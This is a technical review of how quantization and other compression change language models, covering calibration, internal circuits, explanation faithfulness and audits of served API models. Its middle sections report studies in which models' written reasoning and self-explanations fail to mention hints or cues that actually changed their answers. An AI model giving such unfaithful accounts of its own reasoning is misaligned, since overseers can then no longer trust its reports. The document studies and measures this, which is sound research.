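When a quantized model is overconfident or underconfident overall, temperature scaling can often correct it without changing any answers. This method divides all the raw scores by a number, T. Engineers choose T by trying different values on held-out questions and keeping the one that gives the correct answers the highest overall probability.

Suppose a model reports 95% confidence on yes-or-no questions but is right only 85% of the time. Confidence of 95% corresponds to a gap of ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, between the raw scores for the two answers, while 85% corresponds to a gap of 1.73. Dividing the scores by T = 1.7 therefore lowers the model's confidence to about 85%, its actual accuracy.

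Yang and colleagues tested this repair on quantized models, fitting one T for each combination of model and dataset. It improved ECE and changed no answers. They also compared several repairs on six multiple-choice datasets:

| Repair | Accuracy | Same answer as the original | Average change in top margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 82.5% | 0.153 |
| Adaptive temperature | 68.3% | 82.5% | 0.239 |
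| Separate scaling for each option | 70.3% | 77.7% | 0.234 |

The last column shows how much the quantized model's top margin, the first choice's lead over the second, differs from the original's. Temperature scaling increased this difference. A repair fitted to the correct answers can improve calibration but move the model further from the original, because the original may also have been miscalibrated. For example, if both models are right 85% of the time, but the original reports 95% confidence and the quantized model reports 93%, lowering the quantized model's confidence to 85% widens the gap between them from two points to ten.

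A team that wants to keep using thresholds tuned for the original model could instead choose T so that the quantized model's confidence matches the original's. The quantized model would then share the original's overconfidence.

Scaling each option separately can change answers, and it made the models slightly more accurate but less like their originals. The trade-off was much larger on three other datasets, where accuracy rose from 62% to 80% while agreement with the original fell from 79% to 69%.

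### Does confidence still pick out the doubtful answers?

Temperature scaling can't repair a model that has become more confident in some wrong answers than in right ones. Suppose the original model gives four answers with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and only the first two are right, so both right answers rank above both wrong ones. In the quantized model, the second answer's confidence falls to 0.7 and the third's rises to 0.8. Accuracy and average confidence are unchanged, but a wrong answer now ranks above a right one. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same number, T. With two options per question, this doesn't change the ranking. With more options, the ranking can shift a little, but T isn't fitted to correct it.

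A common measure of this separation is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. In the example, the AUROC falls from 1 to 0.75 because the wrong answer now has higher confidence in one of the four pairs of right and wrong answers.

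Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, measured it for Llama-3-8B on 3,000 trivia questions, using 16-bit weights and a format with roughly 5 bits per weight:

| Subject | Questions | AUROC at 16 bits | AUROC at about 5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 847 | 0.680 | 0.710 |
| History | 956 | 0.672 | 0.669 |
| Geography | 581 | 0.668 | 0.629 |
| Science | 616 | 0.643 | 0.619 |

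Confidence separated right from wrong answers about equally well in both formats. The average, weighted by the number of questions, fell by only 0.005. Each figure has a sampling error of about 0.02, and the model's word choice was partly random, so even the drop in geography could be noise.

Cacioli emphasises that the four subjects kept the same order, but four items fall into a given order by chance once in 24 times. The order of subjects also doesn't show whether the same answers remained doubtful. The order changed completely under a second measure, which adjusts for how difficult the questions are for the model. He attributes the change to the adjustment, which is unstable when its denominator is small, and recommends the AUROC.

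Yang and colleagues found that, on their multiple-choice datasets, models quantized to 4 bits often became less confident in their correct answers but stayed confident in their wrong ones, which makes doubtful answers harder to pick out. Most of those models had also lost accuracy, so there is still little evidence that confidence can lose its usefulness when accuracy stays the same.

### Counting neurons

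A quantized model could give the same answers as the original, with similar confidence, but compute them differently. To check for this, Singh and Sajjad examined neurons, the individual values that a model's feed-forward layers compute, in the first, middle and last blocks of each model. They mostly used BoolQ, which is not among the datasets on which they report large losses of accuracy, so this comes close to a comparison at equal accuracy.

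They counted a neuron as influential if its attribution on some input, calculated with Integrated Gradients, was more than 80% of the highest in its layer:

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 966 | 1,154 | 1,104 |
| Llama-2 7B | 1,280 | 1,279 | 1,393 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 4,693 | 5,100 | 4,942 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4,111 | 3,878 | 3,765 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,487 | 1,479 | 1,113 |

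Mistral lost a quarter of its influential neurons at 4 bits, mostly in the first block, where the number fell from 513 to 142. Singh and Sajjad suggest that rounding divides the work among more neurons in small models and fewer in large ones, but Llama-2 doesn't fit this pattern, and five models are too few to establish it.

The total can also stay steady despite underlying changes, as it did for recognisable units in pruned image networks. At 8 bits, Llama-2's total number of influential neurons fell by only one, but its first block lost 14 and its middle block gained 11. Even if a block's count stayed the same, different neurons might be influential.

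They also counted dead neurons, whose output stays at or near zero on every input. Rounding barely changed the number. In the first block of OPT-6.7B, the share was 23.35% at 16 bits and 23.43% at 4 bits. The Llama, Qwen and Mistral models had almost none at any precision.

The number of redundant neurons, which carry nearly the same information as each other, changed more. Phi-2 had 907,352 pairs of neurons with a correlation above 0.8 at 16 bits, 748,867 at 8 bits and 781,583 at 4 bits. In Llama-2, the number rose from 21,644 at 16 bits to 24,124 at 8 bits and 23,315 at 4 bits. Strangely, 8-bit quantization changed the number more than 4-bit did in both models, possibly because the 8-bit scheme also rounds the values passing through the network, while the 4-bit scheme rounds only the weights.

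A finer measure can show changes that these counts miss. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Duan, who used a second network to break a model's internal activity into features. Duan found that rounding Gemma-2-2B to 7 bits degraded 18.7% of its active features, although the model became slightly better at predicting text.

### When the rest of the model makes up for the damage

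One reason answers survive quantization is that errors partly cancel inside the model. Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) compared the internal states of quantized and original models layer by layer in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* Each layer's new error tends to point against the error from earlier layers. For example, an error of size 1 and a new error of size 0.5 at a right angle to it combine to 1.12, but if the new error points partly the other way, at 120 degrees, the total is only 0.87. Models with random, untrained weights accumulated errors much faster.

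In this case, the quantized model does roughly the same computation as the original. Gupta and colleagues studied a different possibility, in which damage to one part of the model changes what other parts do. Their test sentences follow templates, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". Some attention heads, called retrieval heads, find "Mary" earlier in the sentence and raise its raw score. Others, called copy-suppression heads, then lower that score somewhat.

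The researchers measured the raw score of the right name minus that of the wrong one. When they damaged the retrieval heads, they could account for the change in this difference exactly:

loss at the output = damage − weaker suppression − backup − normalization

Damage is the drop in the retrieval heads' contribution. Weaker suppression is how much less the copy-suppression heads subtract, since they have a weaker signal to suppress. Backup is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and feed-forward layers. Normalization corrects for the model's final rescaling of its internal values.

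They applied this to the Pythia models, a family trained on the same text in the same order. In one experiment, they switched off retrieval heads until the damage was similar across sizes. These are the results for the smallest and largest models, with 410 million and 12 billion weights:

| | Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | 0.797 | 0.851 |
| Weaker suppression | 0.583 | 0.076 |
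| Backup | 0.161 | 0.144 |
| Normalization | 0.120 | 0.049 |
| Loss at the output | −0.067 | 0.581 |

The small model favoured the right name slightly more than before, while about two thirds of the damage reached the large model's output. The main reason is that the small model has more suppression to release. Suppression normally subtracts about 1.1 from the score difference in the small model, compared with 0.2 in the large one.

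Backup, in which attention heads adjust to compensate for damage, still protected the large 12B model. When Gupta and colleagues stopped selected heads from adjusting, the model's loss rose from 0.581 to 0.878.

Quantization had a similar effect. Rounding ten retrieval heads of the 410M model with a deliberately crude 4-bit scheme lowered their contribution by 1.70, but the output fell by only 0.54. With a better 4-bit scheme, the share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest, though not steadily. In the OPT family, it rose from 41% to 98%.

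Most answers probably stayed the same despite these changes. The score difference is normally about 4.3 in the 410M model, so losing 0.54 would rarely make the wrong name score higher. The experiment therefore shows that a model can keep its answers while the parts that produce them contribute very different amounts than before, a change that would not appear in a benchmark score.

It is less clear how often ordinary quantization causes such a shift, because the researchers rounded only the retrieval heads, left the copy-suppression heads intact, and used templates that test a single skill. The result also doesn't mean that quantization harms large models more in practice. Dutta and colleagues usually found fewer flips in larger models, and Proskurina and colleagues found that larger models mostly stayed closer to their originals. Gupta and colleagues compared equal amounts of damage, but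 ordinary quantization may damage a large model less.

### Surviving and lost answers

Average accuracy mixes questions that a quantized model still answers correctly with questions it now gets wrong. To separate them, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, tested four models of 7 to 9 billion weights on simple facts, such as the capital of a country, and kept only the facts that the original model got right. After 4-bit quantization with GPTQ, Llama-3.1-8B got 27% of these facts wrong, and the other three models each got about 12% wrong.

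The question of equal accuracy concerns the answers that survived quantization. For these, the researchers measured the probability of the correct answer after each layer, as if the model had stopped there. In the 4-bit Llama, it rose through the layers much as it did in the original. Attention and the outputs of the feed-forward layers also stayed close to the original's. This supports the view that 4-bit models usually reach the same answer in much the same way. But the answers that survived are also the cases where rounding did the least harm, so some similarity is expected.

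Even when the 4-bit model got a fact wrong, much of the original computation remained. The correct answer usually stayed among the model's top few choices, and the feed-forward outputs had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the original's. Zhou and colleagues also copied the original's internal state into the quantized model at the last word of the fact's subject, such as a country's name. Doing this in early layers significantly restored the correct prediction, so the later layers could still use the information.

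In Llama, much of the harm began in the early layers. Keeping only the first two layers at 8 bits, which raised the average to 4.25 bits per weight, recovered 68% of the lost answers. Amplifying the raw scores from the layer with the most confident prediction raised this to 75%. These figures cover only lost answers, so they don't show whether the amplification made any correct answers wrong.

At 2 bits, accuracy on these facts fell to zero. In the feed-forward layers, more than 30% of the values that switch neurons on or off changed sign, and the most active neurons were mostly different ones. Rounding just the first two layers of Llama to 2 bits cut accuracy from 100% to 42% on facts the model otherwise got right, even with every later layer at full precision. The 2-bit model works differently from the original, but its zero accuracy on these facts already shows that the two aren't equivalent.

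### Weights for knowledge and for reasoning

The point at which compression becomes risky varies by model and method. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2026) compares quantized, pruned and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, a large model that works through problems step by step. It tests them on competition mathematics, logic, the order of events and questions that require combining several facts. A quantized version that used different precisions for different parts of the model, averaging 2.51 bits per weight, scored close to the original.

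The study also looks for the weights that matter most by comparing average internal activity across different kinds of reasoning and estimating how much changing each part's activity would affect the output. The number of weights mattered more for remembering facts than for reasoning, so pruning and distillation, which reduce that number, put knowledge at particular risk.

This seems to conflict with *UNICOMP*, where pruning and distillation harmed reasoning scores more than knowledge scores. The tests may explain part of the difference, because *UNICOMP* measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and recognising the right answer is easier than recalling a fact unaided. The models also differed, since R1 and its distilled versions had special training in reasoning.

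In distilled versions, one set of weights in the last feed-forward layer was among the most important for reasoning. Current quantization methods rounded the last layer and some feed-forward weights too coarsely, and protecting 2% of all weights raised average accuracy by 6.57%. Engineers can use that result to recover lost accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the 2.51-bit version, whose scores stayed close to the original's, still reasons the same way.

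## Models' own written explanations after quantization

A self-explanation is the text a language model generates when a user asks it to explain its own answer. LIME and SHAP instead compute an attribution from outside the model. Quantization doesn't change LIME's procedure, but it does change the weights that generate self-explanations. It might therefore make the explanations worse even if the model still reaches its answers the same way, or change how the model reaches its answers while the explanations stay the same.

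Models' explanations of their own answers can be unfaithful even without compression. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes how a model can take a shortcut from the question to the answer, so that its written reasoning may be plausible but does not affect the result. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer.

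Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions. One cue stated that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, and another placed an answer in a block of data before the question. When a cue changed a model's answer to the suggested one, the researchers checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the cue. Three ordinary chat models, with 7, 8 and 32 billion weights, acknowledged it in only 0–11% of such cases, so the rate is already low without quantization.

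### Six models and three tests

In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) tested whether quantization makes self-explanations worse. They compared two Llama 3 models (8 and 70 billion weights) and four Qwen 2.5 models (7, 14, 32 and 72 billion) with their quantized versions, 28 in all. They quantized the models with GPTQ, AWQ and bitsandbytes, a software library that rounds most weights to 4 or 8 bits and keeps unusually large ones at 16.

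Each model produced two kinds of explanation. For free-text explanations, it was prompted to think step by step before answering questions from eSNLI (SNLI's sentence pairs with human explanations added), HealthFC (whether a health claim is true, false or unknown) and ECQA (commonsense questions). For counterfactual examples, it had to edit an input just enough to change its own answer, for example by turning "a delightful film" into "a dreadful film". These inputs came from eSNLI, news articles and film reviews.

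The biasing-features test adds a hint to the prompt, such as a set of solved examples in which the right answer is always A. If the hint changes the model's answer and the explanation doesn't mention the hint, the explanation counts as unfaithful.

CC-SHAP, which uses no hint, calculates how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of values on a scale from −1 to 1. The score is low if, for example, "not" contributed most to the answer but "film" contributed most to the explanation. A high score means the answer and the explanation depend on the same words, but the explanation can still be wrong about them.

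In the self-consistency check for counterfactuals, the model classifies the text it rewrote. If the model rewrote a review to make it negative and then classifies the new version as negative, the example passes.

The biasing-features score seems to count an answer as faithful whenever the hint fails to change it. If a hint changed 10 of 100 answers and none of those ten explanations mentioned it, the score would still be 90%. This would explain why Qwen2.5-7B scored 90.2% on eSNLI, while Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that the same model acknowledged their cues in at most 4% of the cases where the cues affected its answer. The score may therefore fall after quantization because the model follows hints more often, not because its explanations omit more.

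### Small averages and large exceptions

Wang and colleagues report that faithfulness fell by an average of 3.9% for free text and 1.5% for counterfactuals. On the biasing-features test, the average fall for free text was 3.4 points, but only 1.6 points without the 4-bit GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-14B.

These are some of the largest changes, with the accuracy of the same models on the same datasets:

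| Model and method | Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Biasing features (%) | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, GPTQ 4-bit | eSNLI | 69.5 → 78.5 | 90.0 → 41.8 | 0.819 → 0.895 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, GPTQ 4-bit | HealthFC | 45.1 → 36.6 | 94.3 → 49.4 | 0.804 → 0.900 |
| Llama3-70B, bitsandbytes 4-bit | eSNLI | 60.5 → 62.4 | 87.0 → 83.4 | 0.741 → 0.278 |
| Llama3-8B, GPTQ 4-bit | HealthFC | 59.4 → 63.1 | 84.3 → 68.0 | 0.745 → 0.584 |
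| Llama3-8B, bitsandbytes 4-bit | HealthFC | 59.4 → 39.4 | 84.3 → 64.0 | 0.745 → 0.749 |

The Qwen model's accuracy rose by nine points on one dataset and fell by almost nine on the other, so its collapse on the biasing-features test is not a case of equal accuracy. The collapse may also be specific to this version, because the 8-bit GPTQ version of the same model scored 92.0% on eSNLI. The rise in CC-SHAP doesn't contradict the collapse, because a model that had become much more suggestible would fail the biasing-features test, but CC-SHAP, which uses no hints, would not detect the change.

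Llama3-70B shows the opposite pattern, with nearly equal accuracy after quantization. It resisted hints about as well as before, but its CC-SHAP score fell by 0.463, meaning its explanations no longer depended on the same words as its answers. The researchers don't report how much CC-SHAP varies between reruns, so part of the drop could be noise, though the drop is very large.

The clearest case of lost faithfulness at equal accuracy is the 4-bit GPTQ version of Llama3-8B on HealthFC, where both faithfulness scores fell. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 350 questions. In a test of that size, sampling error could easily produce the 3.7-point rise in accuracy, but not the 16.3-point fall in the biasing-features score. However, an accuracy of about 60% could partly reflect a habit of giving the most common of the three possible verdicts.

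In the last row, accuracy fell by 20 points too, so a benchmark would have revealed that this version was not a good replacement.

### When accuracy held

Wang and colleagues give accuracy for eSNLI and HealthFC but not for ECQA, so only 56 combinations of quantized model and dataset can be checked. In 39 of them, accuracy changed by less than four points. Across those 39, the biasing-features score fell by 1.4 points on average, and in 34 it changed by less than five points. Four of the five exceptions were quantized versions of Llama3-8B. Two of those four were on eSNLI, where the original model's accuracy was 34.5%, about the level of guessing.

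The two model families differ more sharply on CC-SHAP, which changed by at most 0.033 in the 28 Qwen combinations but fell in ten of the 11 Llama combinations. The GPTQ and AWQ versions of Llama came from a third party, while Qwen's developers published their own, so quantization quality may differ. But that difference can't explain the largest fall, which occurred with bitsandbytes.

The averages also don't show changes in both directions, just as accuracy doesn't show how many answers flipped between right and wrong. On the biasing-features test, 8.5% of explanations went from faithful to unfaithful after quantization and 4.7% went the other way. About 13% changed, but the share of faithful explanations fell by less than four points.

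Accuracy can also fall with little loss of faithfulness. All five quantized versions of Qwen2.5-7B lost 12 to 15 points of accuracy on HealthFC, but their faithfulness scores on the biasing-features test fell by at most 2.3 points. Even the 8-bit versions lost that much accuracy, so the original may have been run with different settings.

Wang and colleagues conclude that quantization remains a good way to compress models. They call the average losses modest but advise testing explanations for each intended use, because the large drops are hard to predict. The 39 combinations with stable accuracy support both points.

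Their claim that larger models keep their faithfulness better has less support. The average fall on the biasing-features test was smaller for Llama3-70B (3.0 points) than for Llama3-8B (5.7), but about the same for Qwen2.5-72B (0.7) and Qwen2.5-7B (0.6). The evidence better supports their recommendation to use a large quantized model rather than a small original when faithfulness matters. On eSNLI, Qwen2.5-72B at 4 bits scored at least 95.4%, compared with 90.2% for the original 7B model.

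### Asking the model which words mattered

In a smaller experiment on eSNLI, the researchers asked the models to list the words that mattered most to their answers. The share of lists that passed a faithfulness test fell in 24 of the 28 quantized models. Four of the 28 had accuracy changes of four points or more on eSNLI. Across the other 24, the share fell by an average of 2.7 points, with declines in 21 models.

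The 8-bit GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-7B was almost as accurate as the original (87.3% against 87.4%), but the share of faithful lists fell from 36.2% to 28.3%. The AWQ version of the same model showed no loss.

Scores fell in 21 of 24 comparisons, which is the most consistent sign in the study that self-explanations get slightly worse while accuracy holds. The result is less conclusive than that count suggests because, as in the MT-Bench comparison, all quantized versions of a model are compared with the same score for the original.

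### Counterfactual examples

Quantization had no consistent effect on the self-consistency check. Averaged over the 28 quantized models, the share of counterfactuals that passed fell by 2.9 points on film reviews, rose by 1.6 on news articles and rose by 0.2 on eSNLI. We have no accuracy figures for the reviews or the news articles, so we can't tell whether the fall on reviews happened at equal accuracy.

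A higher pass rate isn't always an improvement. With 4-bit GPTQ, Llama3-8B's pass rate on news rose from 48.8% to 65.2%, but its word changes averaged 1.6 times the length of the article. A model that replaces the whole article can easily change its answer without revealing what the answer depended on.

### What people thought of the explanations

Wang and colleagues also asked 48 native English speakers to rate eSNLI explanations from three of the Qwen models (7B, 32B and 72B) and from their GPTQ and AWQ versions. Each person rated 15 explanations for trustworthiness and coherence on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers report that quantization lowered the ratings by up to 8.5%. Averaging their published ratings over the three originals and the nine quantized versions gives:

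| Rating | Originals | Quantized versions |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, trustworthiness | 3.42 | 3.05 |
| Free text, coherence | 3.38 | 3.07 |
| Counterfactuals, trustworthiness | 3.90 | 3.16 |
| Counterfactuals, coherence | 3.64 | 2.96 |

By these averages, ratings for counterfactuals fell by about 19%, which is hard to reconcile with either the 8.5% or the paper's statement that the gap for counterfactuals was 1.3%.

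The average ratings for individual models are noisy. The 48 people gave 720 pairs of ratings, or about 30 for each model and kind of explanation. If single ratings have a standard deviation of about 1, each average has a standard error of about 0.18. People rated the free-text explanations from the AWQ version of Qwen2.5-72B as more coherent than the original's (3.71 against 3.50) but less trustworthy (2.92 against 3.38), and chance could explain either difference. The averages over all the quantized versions are more reliable.

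Accuracy on eSNLI changed by at most 2.2 points in each of the nine quantized versions, so the user study compares models of nearly equal accuracy. Their faithfulness also barely changed. The biasing-features score fell by 0.8 points on average, CC-SHAP stayed almost the same, and the pass rate of counterfactuals rose by about one point. People trusted the explanations less even though, by these tests, they were about as faithful as before. In pruned models, by contrast, Tropeano and colleagues found that explanations often became less faithful but still matched human judgment.

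The two results are compatible because ratings measure how plausible an explanation is, not how faithful it is. For counterfactuals, participants judged only a rewritten sentence, and it isn't obvious what makes such a sentence "trustworthy".

People can test an explanation more directly by using it to predict what the model will do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) calls this simulatability and treats it as a special case of faithfulness. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a second language model predicted how the first would answer an altered question, with and without the first model's explanation of its original answer. Fluent explanations did not always improve the predictions. Wang and colleagues did not include such a test.

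### Language models as judges

Since human ratings are expensive, Wang and colleagues also had three language models (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma3-27B) rate the explanations from the user study. No judge's scores correlated significantly with the human ratings.

For free text, the highest correlations between the judges' scores and people's were about 0.5. The judges may agree moderately with people, but with only 12 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B both gave their lowest trustworthiness score to the AWQ version of Qwen2.5-32B, which people also trusted least. But DeepSeek-R1 gave almost every model an average above 4.7 out of 5, so its scores had little room to show smaller losses.

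The judges did worse on counterfactuals, where their ratings correlated weakly or negatively with people's. For Qwen2.5-72B, 8-bit GPTQ lowered the human trustworthiness rating from 4.30 to 2.92, while the score given by the judge DeepSeek-R1 rose from 2.20 to 2.73. The researchers suggest that the judges respond to surface features such as fluency and length. A team using such a judge to approve a quantized model could miss a change that users would notice.

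### Reasoning traces

Reasoning models write a long trace of intermediate steps before they answer, and users may read it as an explanation. Research on quantizing these models has mostly measured accuracy and trace length. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) describes longer traces as a hidden drawback of low-precision models, even when their final answers stay accurate. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that 4-bit weights had little effect on accuracy or trace length in a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. At 3 bits, traces were 32% longer in one test, though a longer trace is not necessarily a less faithful explanation.

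Oladri, Priya and Wu (2026), in *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, claim that 4-bit quantization changes how models reason while accuracy falls by at most 3.1 points, but their evidence is weak. They counted correct answers whose written reasoning was incomplete. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of these answers fell from 29.9% at 32 bits to 13.8% at 16 bits and 13.6% at 4 bits, so nearly all the change came before the 4-bit step. The fall also means that the written reasoning became more complete, yet they conclude that the problem grew. Even complete written steps may not be the ones that led to the answer.

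For distillation, *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tested whether a student attends to the same sentences as its teacher when both process 128 of the teacher's traces. Training the student on the teacher's traces raised their agreement by only 0.04 to 0.08, depending on the measure. On one measure, agreement rose from 0.70 to 0.78, so most of it was present before the student trained on this teacher's traces.

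The cue experiment by Lewis-Lim and colleagues also included reasoning models. These are the results for three models with 32 billion weights on commonsense questions with five options:

| Model | Accuracy without written reasoning | Accuracy with it | Acknowledged data cue | Acknowledged professor cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (ordinary chat model) | 87% | 86% | 1% | 2% |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning model) | 84% | 87% | 72% | 42% |
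| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | 19% | 86% | 41% | 33% |

The three models are almost equally accurate when they write out their reasoning. The distilled model performs at the level of guessing without it, while the other two are nearly as accurate without it. The three also differ greatly in how often they acknowledge the data cue. The table therefore shows that equal accuracy reveals little about whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. It doesn't measure what distillation changed, because none of the three is a compressed copy of another and DeepSeek-R1 itself was not in the test.

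The ranking also depends on the task and the cue. On graduate-level science questions, the distilled model acknowledged the professor cue slightly more often than QwQ-32B (43% against 41%), but acknowledged the data cue about half as often (17% against 33%). *Lie to Me* (2026) likewise describes faithfulness as depending on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

A model's answer may depend on its written reasoning even when that reasoning omits what influenced the answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that distilled models changed their initial answer after reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with about 25% for the other kinds of model. In the two smaller distilled models, reasoning that never acknowledged a cue suggesting a particular answer still often raised the model's confidence in that answer.

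## How to test a replacement before and after deployment

Most people who use a large language model never see its weights. Their software sends text to a provider's API (an interface through which programs use a service over the internet) and gets text back. The provider can quantize the model to save money, or change the software that runs it, without changing the model's name. Users who suspect a change can usually examine only the model's outputs.

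### Comparing two samples of text

In *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), an auditor sends the same prompts many times to both the API and a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether the two samples of replies could have come from the same source. A single reply isn't enough to tell, because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

The test compares replies position by position and counts the tokens that match. If the API runs the same model, its replies should match the trusted ones about as well as the trusted ones match each other. The distance between the two sources is

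distance = match within trusted replies + match within API replies − 2 × match between the two

where each term is an average over pairs of replies to the same prompt. Suppose the reply is a single word, and the trusted copy answers "yes" 90% of the time and the API 70%. Two trusted replies then match with a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, two API replies with 0.58, and one of each with 0.66. The distance is 0.82 + 0.58 − 1.32 = 0.08. For identical sources it would be 0.

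The replies from two models can differ by chance when the samples are small. To estimate how large a distance chance alone produces, the auditor can pool all the replies, split them randomly into two groups and recalculate the distance, repeating the whole process perhaps 1,000 times. If 12 of the 1,000 random splits give a distance at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is 0.012.

In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test detected quantized and watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints (each one model served by one provider) that offered Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from Meta's released weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

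A large distance does not necessarily mean lower accuracy. On a set of programming tasks, the distance between two sources explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy differences. Some pairs were far apart because both sources failed in different ways.

### Small changes and honest providers

Quantization is harder to detect than a switch to a different model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell whether a text came from an original model or its 8-bit version. The classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Benchmarks helped little, since Llama-3 70B scored 78.17% on MMLU and its 8-bit version scored 77.84%. The test by Gao and colleagues detected quantization of a smaller model less than 20% of the time, so its power evidently depends on the model. For a larger model, the test did no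 better than chance when only a fifth of the replies came from the quantized version.

Checking for identical text doesn't work either. Cai and colleagues switched off random word choice and compared 100 replies from several API services with those of their own copies of the models. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because the hardware and software differed. The probabilities a model gives to each token are more informative, but many providers don't release them.

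Honest providers also change a model's outputs by choosing a temperature, discouraging repetition or adding their own instructions (a system prompt) to every request. To allow for such choices, *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measures how improbable each reply is under a trusted copy of the model, fits one temperature to the whole batch, and counts the replies that are still far too improbable. A changed setting tends to shift all the replies together, while occasionally substituting another model leaves a few outliers.

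With 200 requests, the method raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits at each of 26 ordinary endpoints. When a different model wrote 10% of the replies, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two older tests, including an adapted version of the one by Gao and colleagues, detected no such substitution after the researchers recalibrated them to tolerate legitimate variation.

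A compressed model can pass this audit, because Mei and colleagues count 8-bit and 4-bit weights among the legitimate settings. Three endpoints that served Qwen3.8-27B at 4 bits failed at most 0.3% of audits. An endpoint that added its own system prompt to the same model failed 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones.

Other studies report the same problem. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that providers' system prompts cause text-based tests to wrongly flag honest providers, and instead compares which tools the models choose. Miao (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, found that a provider can fail an audit because its configuration changed, even when the model is the same. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) includes a useful control, a comparison of two independent runs of the same 16-bit model, and finds that the chance of detecting a change in precision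 depends on the model.

### A model's maker checks other providers

The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, which lets many other companies serve them. It released *K2 Vendor Verifier* to check whether those companies serve the models correctly. The test focuses on tool calls, in which a model uses other software, for example to run a search.

The test replays a fixed set of conversations and scores two things, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a page on an adaptation of it. The first is how closely the vendor's model matches Moonshot's own service in when it calls a tool, measured by an F1 score. If Moonshot's service calls a tool in 100 conversations, the vendor's model in 90, and both in 80, the score is 2 × 80 / (100 + 90), or 0.84. The second is whether the calls have the required format.

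A replacement can format every tool call correctly and still make fewer calls than the original. In results from November 2025, Moonshot's service made 1,958 tool calls and the vendor Fireworks made 1,703 on the same test, or 13% fewer. Every call from both had the right format. Moonshot's own faster service made 1,984, so some variation is normal.

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes how the company later extended the project. The new version has six checks, covering API settings, two kinds of image task, long mathematics solutions, tool calls and programming. It includes the mathematics because long outputs expose quantization damage that short benchmarks miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each.

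Moonshot found that wrong settings for temperature and related parameters, rather than the weights, caused many of the low scores users had reported. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, recommends versions of Kimi K2 with updated chat templates, which turn a conversation into the text a model receives. A team should therefore test a compressed model with the same software, settings and templates it will use in service. It should also test the exact file it will deploy, since *Broken on Arrival* (2026) documents quantized models in public registries that don't work at all.

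### What an audit result means

Audits of served models detect differences in outputs but seldom identify the cause, which could be quantized weights, a different model, a new system prompt or a software error. Passing an audit means that the test found no difference on the prompts it used. These audits also do not measure whether the model's explanations are faithful or similar to the original's.

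In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models without documenting where it comes from. They used a fingerprinting tool that sends set questions and finds the known model with the most similar replies. For 11 of 24 endpoints, the closest match was a different model from the one being sold. In two of those 11, the match was a larger model from the same family, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini. A reseller trying to save money would be unlikely to substitute a larger model, so some of the matches may be wrong.

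One endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Zhang and colleagues tested the two models directly. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 44.61% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.93%. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, they scored 14.44% and 3.33%, though that gap amounts to only about three of the 30 problems. Still, two unrelated models scored nearly the same on GPQA, so a matching score isn't enough even to confirm that an endpoint serves the right model.

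Providers can also change a model after someone has checked it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour and recorded the probabilities for one token of the reply. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. At GPT-4.1's prices, their test costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues.

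In local experiments, the method detected the removal of about one weight in 1,000, but it can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. It also requires probabilities that only 23% of the endpoints Chauvin and colleagues could reach on a large API marketplace returned. It works best for deciding when to run a fuller test.

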